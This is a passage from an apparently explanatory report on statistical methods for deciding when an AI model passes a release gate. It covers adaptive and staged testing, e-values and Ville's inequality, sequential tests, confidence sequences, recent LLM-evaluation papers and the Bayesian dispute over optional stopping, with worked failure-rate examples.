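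Cyrus Mehta and Stuart Pocock built a design on this result in 2011. *Properties of the weighted log-rank test in the design of confirmatory studies* (2018) describes its three zones. In the favorable zone, conditional power already meets the trial's target, so the sample size stays the same. In the promising zone, conditional power is below the target but above a preset minimum, and the investigators add patients. Below that minimum, they keep the original sample size. The minimum can be somewhat lower than 50% if the plan caps the increase.

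This does not justify extending a completed test that narrowly failed. At an interim look, the team still has planned tasks left, and the comparison is between a longer and a shorter continuation. After a completed test, the alternative to an extension is a final block, under which a borderline model has no chance of release, so any extension that could lead to release increases that chance. The formula leads to the same conclusion, because at t = 1 the required score is b itself, so a result in the safe range has already passed.

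One failure in 29 tasks therefore isn't promising in Mehta and Pocock's sense, even though a 3.4% failure rate looks good. The 29-task plan's conditional error drops to zero after the first failure, even if that failure comes on the third task. If the team had adopted the 35+13 plan, one failure would have left a conditional error of 25.4%.

Statisticians disagree about whether these designs are worth using even where they are valid. Lewis (2023), in *An introduction to group sequential methods*, calls the promising zone arguably the main competitor to group sequential designs and considers it an open question which is more efficient. Anderson and Pedley are more skeptical. They find that designs based on conditional power sometimes have small advantages but can easily be very inefficient, and that the chosen sample size may reveal the interim result. They expect a group sequential design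 to be better in many cases.

Conditional power varies widely with chance, which is part of the difficulty. In their example, it is 89% for an interim score of 2.0, 58% for 1.5 and 21% for 1.0. A treatment that works exactly as planned has an expected interim score of about 2.0, but scores below 1.5 about 30% of the time. A sample size based on such a result therefore partly reflects noise. For a release gate, it is usually simpler to plan a generous maximum sample size and stop early if the results allow.

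### What drug regulators ask for

The most relevant official guidance is for clinical trials. On 25 June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry, endorsed E20, a draft guideline on adaptive trials. The US Food and Drug Administration published the draft as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). It covers changes that investigators plan before a trial starts and make based on interim results, but not unplanned changes.

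The draft warns that adjusting the sample size after an interim look can more than double the error rate if the analysis ignores the adjustment, which is consistent with the theoretical maximum of 11.5% for a 5% limit. It says investigators should specify the number and timing of looks, the kind of change they might make, the expected rule for making it, and the method of analysis. It generally recommends methods that remain valid even if investigators depart from the expected rule. The conditional error approach is one such method for changes in sample size. The draft also recommends keeping changes few and simple in confirmatory trials, and says that investigators need to clearly justify using an adaptive design.

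Industry groups broadly welcomed the draft ICH E20 guideline, though one respondent cited in RAPS's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20* pointed out that many of its considerations apply equally to ordinary trials. The EU comment period ended on 30 November 2025, according to *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials*.

The 2025 draft of E20 still appears to be the current version. ICH adopted a different guideline at its June 2026 assembly, and *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) does not list E20 among those on which working groups reported progress. The November adoption covered in RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* concerned drug stability testing. A team that borrows from E20 should therefore treat it as a draft, but the need to plan changes in advance follows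 from the arithmetic, even if the text changes.

### Staged testing of vision-language models

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, an ACL 2026 paper by Ofir Arviv and colleagues at IBM Research, applies Pocock's limits to AI evaluation. It uses existing results from a public leaderboard for 206 vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The method starts with 600 of the full test's 14,400 examples, then adds batches of 100 and checks after each batch whether testing can stop.

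The number of examples needed depends on what the user wants to know. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took about 20% of the examples, and estimating it to within 1.5 points took about half. Among 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models, comparing those that differed by more than two points usually took no more than 40% of the data, while comparing those closer than 1.2 points typically took all of it.

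Arviv and colleagues' staged method separated 76% of the pairs with 95% confidence, compared with 55% for a fixed test of 1,200 examples. But the staged method could use up to 12 times as many examples when a comparison was close, so this result does not show that it gets more out of each example. They note that the fixed method is statistically more powerful for a given sample size. The advantage of the staged method is that it uses more examples on the comparisons that need them.

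Two of the experiments resemble a release gate. In one, a new model had to beat the current one by at least two points, and testing stopped once that improvement was established or looked unlikely. Testing used 63% of the examples on average. In the other, the method discarded models that scored below 60 points and estimated the rest to within two points. It discarded 86 models early and used 30% of the examples, compared with 50% without the threshold.

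The method assumes that observations are independent, that the test score is approximately normal, and that the number of looks is set in advance. Arviv and colleagues write that a user can in principle stop for any reason and keep the guarantee. This covers stopping before the planned maximum, but not adding another look after the last planned one. They do not correct for comparing many pairs of models, so the 5% limit applies to each comparison, not to a whole ranking.

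The normal approximation is reasonable for hundreds of examples with mid-range scores, but much less reliable for a gate where the team expects zero or one failure. A team with 48 tasks should calculate its limits from exact binomial probabilities, as in the 35+13 plan, and use the published Pocock or O'Brien-Fleming levels only when it expects enough failures for the approximation to hold.

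## Methods that allow testing to continue at any time

Every staged plan has a last look, and a model that has not passed by then stays blocked. With anytime-valid methods, the team can check the results after every task, stop whenever it likes and resume later, and the false-release rate stays within the error limit. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) argue that disapproval has done little to stop researchers from checking their results repeatedly, and that statisticians should give them tools that allow repeated checks. They cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

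The basic tool is the e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the model does not meet the requirement.

### An e-value for the running example

The team starts with an e-value of 1. It multiplies the value by 1.1 each time the model passes a task and by 0.1 each time it fails one. It releases the model when the value reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% error limit.

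If the model's true failure rate is p, the average multiplier is

(1 − p) × 1.1 + p × 0.1 = 1.1 − p.

The average multiplier is 1 for a model with a failure rate of exactly 10% and less than 1 for any worse model, so the e-value of a model that misses the requirement doesn't grow on average. For a model with a 1% failure rate, the average multiplier is 1.09, so the e-value tends to rise.

Ramdas and colleagues explain e-values as bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets all the money they have on each task. Each dollar becomes $1.10 if the model passes and 10 cents if it fails. If the model fails at least 10% of tasks, the gambler cannot expect to make money, whatever rule they use for quitting.

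The error limit follows from an inequality Jean Ville proved in 1939. Suppose the gambler quits on reaching $20, and let q be the chance that this ever happens. The gambler's wealth is never negative, so it averages at least 20q at the end. It also averages at most $1, because the game does not favor the gambler. So 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 5%. Ville's inequality covers the highest value the e-value ever reaches, so the limit holds whatever the team's reasons for stopping or continuing.

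### The price in tasks

With no failures, release takes 32 tasks, because the e-value is still below the threshold after 31 passes (1.1³¹ is 19.2) and above it after 32 (1.1³² is 21.1). Each failure divides the e-value by ten, and the model needs about 24 more passes to make up for it. The table compares the e-value method with the single-look plans, and with moving from one of those plans to the next after each blocked result.

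| Failures | Tasks needed, single look | Tasks needed, e-value | False release so far, extending from plan to plan | False release so far, e-value | Release of a 1% model so far, e-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 32 | 4.7% | 3.4% | 72.5% |
| 1 | 46 | 57 | 7.2% | 4.3% | 90.7% |
| 2 | 61 | 82 | 9.0% | 4.6% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 76 | 107 | 10.3% | 4.7% | 98.6% |

If testing continues indefinitely, the e-value's false-release rate levels off at about 4.8%, while a 1% model is certain to be released eventually, after 42.7 tasks on average.

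After one failure in 29 tasks, the e-value is 1.1²⁸ × 0.1 = 1.44, and the model has to pass 28 more tasks in a row rather than 17. A model with a 1% failure rate does so 75% of the time, and a model with a 10% failure rate does so 5% of the time. The method is also stricter after a perfect start. The e-value after 29 passes is only 15.9, so the team has to run three more tasks before it can release a model that it could already have released under the 29-task plan.

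The team has to accept this stricter treatment of good results before seeing any. If it releases the model after 29 tasks without a failure and uses the e-value only when a task fails, a model with a 10% failure rate has about a 5.9% chance of being released.

### Wald's test and confidence sequences

The multipliers 1.1 and 0.1 are likelihood ratios. A model with a 1% failure rate passes a task with probability 0.99, and a model with a 10% rate passes with probability 0.9, so the ratio for a pass is 0.99/0.9, or 1.1. For a failure it is 0.01/0.1, or 0.1. The e-value is therefore the probability of the results for a 1% model divided by their probability for a 10% model. Because both rates are fixed, it is also a Bayes factor, the measure of evidence in Bayesian testing. Ramdas and colleagues note that, of all bets against one specific rate, this ratio makes the gambler's money grow fastest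 in the long run when the other specific rate is true.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, set out in full in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), uses the same ratio. Testing stops when the ratio rises above one limit or falls below another. For a 5% error limit and a 90% chance of releasing a model that fails 1% of tasks, Wald's approximate limits are 18 and 0.105. The team releases the model if the first 31 tasks are all clean. It blocks the model if the first task fails, or if a second failure comes by the 26th task.

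Wald and Wolfowitz (1948, *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*) proved that no test with the same or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. The result applies only to the average number of tasks for models at exactly 1% or 10%. It does not limit the number of tasks a single evaluation may need, and it does not cover models between those two rates.

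A team that wants an estimate as well as a decision can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of confidence intervals, one computed after each task. There is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals in the series contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that guarantee only for one sample size chosen in advance.

To build a confidence sequence, the team computes an e-value for every possible failure rate and keeps the rates whose e-value has not reached 20. In the running example, it could test each rate r by betting that the true rate is a tenth of r. Each pass then multiplies the e-value by (1 − r/10)/(1 − r), and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. When r is 10%, these multipliers are the familiar 1.1 and 0.1. After 29 clean tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is 10.8%, compared with 9.8% for the fixed plan, and after 100 it is 3.3%, compared with 3.0%. The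 team can release the model whenever the upper limit falls to 10%.

### Combining separate studies

Researchers can multiply e-values from successive studies, even if someone ran the later study only because the earlier one was inconclusive. If one lab's tasks give an e-value of 4 and another lab then gets 6 on new tasks, the combined value is 24, which is enough for release. The second lab can choose its multipliers after reading the first lab's results, as long as it does so before running its own tasks.

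P-values don't have this property. If a borderline model takes two independent tests whose p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the product of the two p-values is below 0.05 about 20% of the time.

The product of e-values has to include every study. If three labs test a model and the developer multiplies only the two highest e-values, the guarantee no longer holds. The later study also has to provide new evidence about the same claim. If two labs use the same tasks, multiplying their e-values counts some evidence twice. The average of the two is still a valid e-value, so e-values of 4 and 6 would combine to give 5.

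### What can still go wrong

Ville's inequality requires the average multiplier for each new task to be at most 1, given all the results so far. Related tasks can violate this condition, for example when they come in families of three that the model either passes or fails together. Once a model passes the first task in a family, it is certain to pass the other two, and each pass raises the e-value by 10% without adding evidence. A model that fails 10% of families has a 31% chance of passing the first 11, which is enough for the e-value to reach 20. Counting each family as one task prevents this problem.

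Adding easier tasks can get a bad model released with these methods, as it can under a fixed plan. Open-ended testing makes adding them more tempting, because a team that keeps testing may run out of the original tasks.

If developers change the model, they have to reset the e-value to 1. Suppose the e-value is 10 when they retrain the model, and the new version has a failure rate of exactly 10%. Carrying the old value over would give the new version about a 50% chance of release.

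A poor choice of multipliers doesn't raise the false-release rate, but it can keep some good models from ever being released. With multipliers of 1.1 and 0.1, the e-value rises in the long run only if the failure rate is below about 4%. A model that fails 5% of tasks meets the requirement, but its e-value tends to fall, and it has only about a 53% chance of ever being released.

A team that expects such a model can bet on 5% instead. The multipliers are then 0.95/0.9 = 1.056 for a pass and 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 for a failure. A model with a 5% failure rate is certain to be released eventually, after about 180 tasks on average. But a run with no failures takes 56 tasks instead of 32, and a model with a 1% failure rate needs about 65 tasks on average instead of 43.

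The team can also split its initial stake of 1 evenly between the two bets and add up the results, which Ramdas and colleagues call the method of mixtures. A clean run then takes 37 tasks, and the team is sure to release both kinds of model eventually. The five extra tasks are worth running when nobody knows how good the model is.

### Estimating a model's score

Several 2026 papers apply these methods to language models, but they limit different errors. *CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's average score and stops testing when the confidence interval is narrow enough. It limits miscoverage, the error in which the interval does not contain the true score.

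The method chooses which answers to grade next, favoring those that seem likely to be informative. A smaller language model helps predict the results on ungraded answers. Both steps could distort the estimate, so the method compares each prediction with the actual grade once it is available and gives more weight to answers that had a low chance of selection. This correction keeps the estimate right on average, which the e-value calculation requires.

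Cer-Eval, an earlier method, updates its grouping of questions as results come in and uses the same results to compute its interval. In a simulation designed to expose the problem this can cause, Cer-Eval's interval missed the true score 16.1% of the time when testing stopped, although the limit was 5%. CELEUS's interval missed it 2.1% of the time.

Tests on three real benchmarks stopped when the interval was five percentage points wide. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, CELEUS typically needed grades for 3,242 of 115,700 questions, compared with 8,144 for a standard e-value method that chose questions at random. Across the three benchmarks, CELEUS reduced the number of grades needed by 54% to 62%. It does not reduce the work of running the model, because it uses the tested model's answers to the whole pool. The method therefore suits evaluations that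 need human graders, but it saves little if running the tasks is the main expense.

A gate could use the interval by releasing a model only when the whole interval is below a 10% failure rate. The false-release rate would then be at most 5%, provided the model does not change and the pool is a random sample from the task population. A small pool would make this difficult. CELEUS allows for the difference between the pool and the population by widening the interval on each side by

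√(ln(2/0.025) / 2N),

where N is the size of the pool. This is 0.6 percentage points for the smallest benchmark in the paper, with 68,221 questions, but 10.5 points for a pool of 200 tasks, even if the team grades all of them. The exact calculations in the running example are far more efficient at that scale.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also build confidence sequences for one model's accuracy and limit miscoverage. They estimate accuracy on a fixed set of questions, so the guarantee does not extend to similar questions outside the set. They use earlier models' results to predict which questions the new model will get right, then ask the questions that should narrow the interval fastest.

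In their simulations with 500 questions, no method of choosing questions was best in every setting, and random choice was often competitive. With one of the two types of e-value, random choice clearly beat the more elaborate rule even when the evaluator knew the model's true chance of answering each question correctly. The elaborate rule rarely picked some questions, so the evaluator had to bet cautiously to allow for them. Predictions from earlier models also helped less when the new model differed from those models. A developer testing an unusually capable model should therefore not count on large savings from this approach.

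### Releasing a single output

In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) use "release" to mean handing over an answer, not releasing a model. They study when a system that repeatedly checks and revises its answer should hand it over. Their method limits the chance that the system hands over any answer to a task it can't solve. This guarantee concerns individual outputs, so it does not show that a model is fit for release.

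An automatic check scores each attempt. Cho and Sun rank this score against the scores of a collection of wrong answers that had also scored well, and convert the rank into a p-value. They turn each p-value into a multiplier and release the answer when the product of the multipliers so far reaches 1 divided by the error limit.

They tested this on programming problems from a benchmark called MBPP+. A small coding model made ten attempts at each problem, the system received the results of 30 tests per attempt, and 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. The model never produced a correct program for 30 of the problems and produced at least one for the other 148.

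| Rule | Released an answer to an unsolved problem | Released an answer to a solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its answer | 76.7% | 78.4% |
| Stable, high test score | 23.3% | 93.2% |
| One p-value below 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Accumulated e-value, 10% limit | 0% | 77.0% |
| Accumulated e-value, 5% limit | 0% | 74.3% |

Many wrong programs had also passed all 30 visible tests, so even a perfect score had a p-value of 14.6%. A single p-value therefore never led to release at the 10% limit. The e-value could still reach the limit by accumulating evidence from several perfect scores.

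There were no false releases on 30 unsolved problems. By the same calculation as in the 29-task plan, this is just enough to show with 95% confidence that the false release rate is below 10%, but not enough to support the 5% limit.

Repeated attempts at one problem also raise the same difficulty as related tasks. For one unsolved problem, all ten programs were wrong but passed 97% of the visible tests, and the e-value rose to 5.5. If they had all passed every visible test, the e-value would have crossed the release threshold of 10 on the sixth attempt. Cho and Sun assume that, whatever has happened so far, high scores on unsolvable problems are no more likely than in their collection of wrong answers. That is hard to believe once the system keeps submitting the same flawed program.

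They do calculate how much small violations matter. If no multiplier exceeds M and the distribution of p-values is off by at most ε at each step, the error limit after T steps grows from α to

α(1 + Mε)ᵀ.

With a 5% limit, a maximum multiplier of 2 and an ε of 5%, ten steps raise it to 13%.

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, also work with repeated answers to a single question. Their e-value rises each time the model gives a chosen answer and falls each time it gives the main competing answer. They use it to limit the chance of wrongly certifying the chosen answer as the model's most common one, though the most common answer can still be incorrect.

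### Can a team avoid the loss of power?

If the team can run at most 46 tasks and uses the e-value, it releases a model with a 1% failure rate only when the model passes the first 32 tasks, which happens 72.5% of the time. Under the fixed 46-task plan, the team releases the same model 92.2% of the time. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives a similar example with 100 normally distributed measurements. A standard fixed test detects the effect 91% of the time. A sequential likelihood ratio test detects it 79% of the time if the true effect size is known, and 47% if it has to be estimated from the data.

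Koning and van Meer prove that this loss of power is avoidable. They take any valid fixed test and track its conditional error, the chance that a borderline model would still pass given the results so far. This chance is an anytime-valid measure of evidence. At the planned end, it gives the same result as the fixed test, so no power is lost there.

The conditional error of the 46-task plan starts at 4.8%, and after one failure in 29 tasks it is 0.9¹⁷, or 16.7%. As in a two-stage trial, the team can then use 16.7% as the error limit for a different test on new tasks. Koning and van Meer extend this idea to any test whose result can lie between 0 and 1.

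The same step works with the ordinary e-value. After one failure in 29 tasks, the e-value is 1.44, so with a 5% error limit, the next test can have an error rate of up to 7.2% (1.44 × 5%). Instead of waiting for 28 more passes, the team could commit to a single test that requires no failures in 25 new tasks. A model that fails 10% of tasks would pass this test 7.18% of the time.

Koning and van Meer's construction allows the plan to be changed before it ends, with no loss. It does little to allow earlier release. In the 46-task plan, the conditional error reaches 100% before the end only if the model passes the first 45 tasks, which saves one task. The construction also does not allow an extension after the end. A fixed test that ends by blocking release has a value of zero, so a new test would have an error limit of zero and could never lead to release. Koning and van Meer acknowledge both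 the fixed end point and the final value of zero, and for these reasons they do not recommend the construction to everyone.

The 29-task plan is equivalent to an extreme e-value, with multipliers of 1/0.9 = 1.11 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The value reaches 21.2 after 29 passes, but a single failure permanently reduces it to zero. With multipliers of 1.1 and 0.1, a clean run takes three more tasks, but the team can continue testing after a failure.

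Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on whether the team cares more about the average sample size or the maximum. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that a fixed test with 2,676 observations has 95% power, while the sequential test has 73% if the investigator checks the result only once, at that sample size. If the investigator can stop at any time, the sequential test needs fewer observations on average than the fixed test. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) also finds that sequential tests have a larger worst-case sample size than fixed tests, but a similar or smaller average.

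For a small gate, a staged plan provides most of the savings in tasks. A team that uses the e-value and gives up at 57 tasks releases a 1% model 90.7% of the time and uses 38.9 tasks on average. The 35+13 plan releases the same model 92.2% of the time, uses 38.2 tasks on average, and has a lower maximum, so a team that can set a maximum in advance should prefer it. The e-value is more useful when nobody knows how long testing will last, for example when several organizations test the same model one after another, or when each task takes days and the budget may change.

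## Whether Bayesian analysis removes the problem

Many Bayesian statisticians think none of these corrections are necessary. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the model's possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior. The team's reason for stopping does not enter the calculation. One failure in 46 tasks therefore gives the same posterior whether the team planned 46 tasks or added 17 after a failed test.

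### Why the stopping rule drops out

Suppose the model fails each task with probability p. If the team planned 46 tasks, the probability of exactly one failure is

46 × p × (1 − p)⁴⁵.

If the team planned 29 tasks and extended, the failure must be among the first 29, because a clean first 29 would have ended the test. The probability of finishing with one failure in 46 is then

29 × p × (1 − p)⁴⁵.

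The formulas differ only in the constant at the front, which cancels when the team compares two failure rates. Under either plan, the result is 7.3 times as probable for a model with a 1% failure rate as for a model with a 10% rate.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of p. According to the likelihood principle, the likelihood contains everything the data show about p, and constant factors make no difference. The stopping rule changes only a constant factor, so it makes no difference either. P-values violate the principle, because one failure in 46 has a p-value of 4.8% under the fixed plan and 7.2% after an extension.

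Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, gives an example adapted from the statistician Leonard Savage. A biologist catches 12 fruit flies, nine with white eyes and three with red, and tests whether the two colors are equally common. The p-value is about 7% if she planned to catch 12 flies, but 3% if she planned to stop at the third red-eyed one, so the same result is significant at the 5% level only under the second plan.

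Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (1963) that "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation." They concluded that researchers could collect data until they had proved their point or run out of money or patience. Anscombe argued in *Sequential Medical Trials* (1963) that error rates were the wrong tool for interpreting clinical trial data and that statisticians should follow the likelihood principle. James Berger and Robert Wolpert wrote the standard defense of that principle, *The Likelihood Principle* (1988). They found it strange that a frequentist, who judges methods by their error rates, could not analyze data without knowing why collection stopped.

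The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the argument outside statistics. *Beautiful Probability* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a case from the physicist E. T. Jaynes in which two doctors test the same treatment. One planned to treat 100 patients, and the other planned to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%. Both stopped at 100 patients with 70 cures. Yudkowsky argues that the doctors' private thoughts cannot change how probable these results are under each hypothesis about the treatment, so both experiments should lead to the same conclusion.

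For a release gate, this argument holds only if the decision to stop carries no information about the model beyond the test results. If a colleague halts an evaluation because she has heard that the model failed badly elsewhere, the halt is itself evidence. The analysis must also include all the data. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a researcher who scraps every unsuccessful batch of 100 patients and publishes the first good one. Suppose a team does this with batches of 28 tasks, and the model fails three tasks in the first batch and none in the second. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the probability that the model misses the 10% requirement is 4.7% based on the second batch alone and 16.6% based on both.

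### The objection from foregone conclusions

Peter Armitage, who later helped calculate the standard table of error rates for repeated looks, raised the main objection in a 1959 discussion recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). He agreed that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but he saw this as a drawback. If an investigator stopped only once the data were far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." He asked whether someone who continued long enough could also make a true hypothesis look to a Bayesian as improbable as they liked.

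Savage replied that this was impossible, and gave the example of an urn that contains either three red balls and a black one or three black balls and a red one. An investigator draws balls and puts each one back, hoping to make the evidence for "mostly red" at least ten times as strong as the evidence for "mostly black". Each red draw multiplies the ratio between the two by three and each black draw divides it by three, so the investigator needs to draw three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever doing so is 1 in 27.

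Armitage's case was harder, because the unknown quantity could lie anywhere on a continuous scale. Savage said that the chance of misleading a Bayesian by a factor of ten was still at most a tenth. That chance is an average over the prior, though, and he conceded that a determined investigator was almost sure to mislead the Bayesian if the true value was only very slightly on the wrong side of the line. This did not trouble him, because a Bayesian with such a prior had been confident from the start that the value was not so close to the line.

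The philosopher Deborah Mayo does find it troubling, because in her account data support a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim had it been false. In *Who is allowed to cheat?*, Mayo (2013) recalls that the Bayesian statistician I. J. Good liked to joke that a non-Bayesian could cheat by stopping while ahead and pretending to have a plane to catch. She answered that non-Bayesians have to report the error rate of the whole procedure, so the Bayesian is the one allowed to cheat. She also rejects the complaint that this makes evidence depend on private intentions, because an experimenter who tries again after each failure has run a different test with a higher chance of error, whatever they intended.

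Fletcher states the objection without relying on error-rate statistics. He calls an experiment unreliable if it has a high probability of supporting a false hypothesis. Anyone who considers the stopping rule irrelevant must then accept that a very unreliable experiment can provide strong support, and that an unreliable experiment can provide as much support as a reliable one. He acknowledges that committed Bayesians may accept both consequences.

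Mayo's position is less demanding than its critics sometimes suggest, because she holds that the p-value accumulates only up to the point where testing actually stops. Berger and Wolpert argued that a frequentist would have to correct even a good result from a planned sample if the researcher admits that she might have continued after a bad one, and that the correction might depend on her chance of winning a grant to continue. Mayo (2025), in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs*, calls this "crazy" (QRPs are questionable research practices). By her reasoning, a clean first 29 tasks keeps its p-value of 4.7% even if the team would have extended after a failure. The false-release rate of that team's gate is still 7.2%.

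This dispute is about what one result shows. Whichever side is right, a team that has promised to keep its error rate below a limit must take the stopping rule into account.

### A Bayesian gate for the running example

Suppose the team uses a uniform prior and releases the model once the posterior probability that its failure rate is below 10% reaches 95%. After k failures in n tasks, the posterior probability that its failure rate is 10% or higher equals the probability that a model with a true failure rate of 10% would have at most k failures in n + 1 tasks. The Bayesian rule therefore needs one task fewer than the classical plans for the same number of allowed failures.

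| Failures | Tasks needed, classical | Tasks needed, Bayesian | Posterior probability that the model misses the requirement | False release so far, classical | False release so far, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 28 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 46 | 45 | 4.8% | 7.2% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 61 | 60 | 4.9% | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 4.7% | 10.3% | 11.2% |

The last two columns are for a model with a failure rate of exactly 10%, tested by a team that adds tasks after every blocked result. The Bayesian gate is slightly worse than the classical one at every step, and both are certain to release this model eventually if testing can continue indefinitely.

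A different guarantee still holds, which is that at most 5% of released models will miss the requirement in the long run if candidates' failure rates follow the prior. The gate releases a model only when the posterior probability that it misses the requirement is at most 5%, so the average of that probability over released models is also at most 5%. This is true for any stopping rule that uses only the data.

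Both statements are true because the false-release rates in the table cover only models with a 10% failure rate, while the Bayesian guarantee covers all released models. Under a uniform prior, very few released models have failure rates just above 10%. The prior assigns only a 1% probability to failure rates between 10% and 11%. It also assumes that half of all candidates fail most of their tasks, and the gate almost never releases those candidates.

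The failure rates of real candidates may be distributed quite differently from the uniform prior. If developers stop training a model once it seems just good enough, many candidates could be close to the limit. Suppose again that 90 of 100 candidates have a failure rate of exactly 10% and the other ten have a rate of 1%. If the gate uses the uniform prior, 38% of the models released after 28 tasks without a failure miss the requirement. Allowing an extension to 45 tasks after one failure raises this to 43%. Yet the calculated probability that a released model misses the requirement is below 5% in every case.

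A team that knew the true mix of good and bad models could use it as the prior. The gate's 95% guarantee would then hold under any stopping rule. But the odds would start at nine to one against the model, so a good model would need 54 clean tasks to reach 95%, instead of 28.

Even a standard choice of prior can matter more than extending the evaluation. Jeffreys' prior, a common default for proportions, gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%. With this prior, a model can be released after only 18 tasks without a failure, and a model that fails 10% of tasks has a 15% chance of passing all 18.

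### When a Bayes factor is also an e-value

The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. If the hypothesis in the denominator is a single fixed failure rate, the Bayes factor is also an e-value, so it limits false releases no matter how often the team checks the results.

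If the fixed hypothesis is true, the average Bayes factor is the sum, over all possible results, of each result's Bayes factor times its probability under the fixed hypothesis. That probability is also the Bayes factor's denominator, so it cancels, leaving the result's probability under the other hypothesis. These probabilities add up to 1, so the average is 1.

For a release gate, the team can calculate the Bayes factor's denominator at a 10% failure rate and average the numerator over any mixture of lower rates chosen before testing. The average Bayes factor is then at most 1 for every model that misses the requirement, since models worse than 10% tend to get lower values. In the example with nine bad candidates for every good one, a 95% posterior requires a Bayes factor of 171. The probability that the gate releases a model with a 10% failure rate is therefore at most 1/171, or about 0.6%.

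The 5% error limit can fail if the denominator of the Bayes factor is an average over many failure rates. With a uniform prior, a Bayesian analysis normally compares the average probability of the results over all failure rates below 10% with the average over all rates above 10%. The second average includes models with such high failure rates that they almost never produce a clean run, so a few passes look like strong evidence of a rate below 10%. This Bayes factor exceeds 20 after 11 straight passes, which a model with a 10% failure rate has a 31% chance of producing. If the denominator uses only the 10% rate and the numerator stays the same, reaching 20 takes 43 straight passes, and the 5% limit holds.

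Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, prove that with an averaged denominator the error limit generally holds only as an average over the prior. They identify exceptions, including a Bayesian version of the t-test, in which it holds for every value of the unknown parameter in the denominator. They also separate three claims that Bayesians make when they say that their methods can handle optional stopping:

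- The posterior is the same whatever the stopping rule.
- The posterior odds are right on average if the prior is right.
- The rate of false positives stays within its limit.

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder defended the second claim in 2014 with simulations. He drew true effects from the prior, generated data, and stopped when the odds reached ten to one for either hypothesis or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with the same odds, the two hypotheses were true in about that proportion, so the odds remained accurate under optional stopping.

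de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated his experiment with one change. They fixed the true effect at a plausible value instead of drawing it from the prior. The reported odds were then somewhat inaccurate with a fixed sample size and much more inaccurate with optional stopping. When testing stopped early, the odds tended to overstate the evidence. They do not dispute Rouder's result for people who truly believe their priors, but argue that most researchers use priors chosen partly for convenience.

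Jeffreys' prior, one of their examples, makes a rate within one percentage point of 0% or 100% about ten times as likely as a rate between 49% and 51%. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would bet at those odds, and most said no. The general formula for the prior also depends on the stopping rule, so an analysis that follows the formula lacks even the first of the three properties.

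### Who needs which guarantee

A developer deciding whether to release a particular model wants to know how likely that model is to miss the requirement. The posterior gives this probability, and the developer may have enough results from earlier candidates to choose a realistic prior. The developer should still check whether other reasonable priors would change the decision.

A regulator has to set one rule for many developers, some of whom would benefit from an optimistic prior. It therefore needs an error limit that covers every model that misses the requirement, even narrowly. A fixed plan, a staged plan or an e-value provides such a limit, but a posterior threshold alone does not. Hendriksen and colleagues make a similar distinction. They suggest that in exploratory research it may be enough for the results to remain interpretable, but that for high-stakes decisions most researchers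 would want error limits that do not depend on the prior.

Skeptical outsiders can apply their own priors to the published counts. For example, someone who believes that 90% of candidates have a 10% failure rate and the rest have a 1% rate would still give a model with one failure in 46 tasks a 55% chance of missing the requirement. Those who do not want to choose a prior can instead use an e-value against the 10% rate, provided the developer fixed the calculation before testing. Both approaches require the developer to report every task it ran, including any failed batch.

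### Stopping when the estimate is precise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a Bayesian tool for reducing the cost of evaluations, in August 2026. AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the units of text that models process. The tool estimates when more runs would add little information, regardless of whether the model has passed a gate.

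*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, which calculates a credible interval after each batch of results. This is a range that contains the model's true score with a stated posterior probability, 97% by default. Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points. It can also stop when the interval is barely shrinking. If neither happens, the evaluation runs to its full planned size. Optstop applies these rules to repeated runs of one task and to whole groups of tasks, and it requires a random task order.

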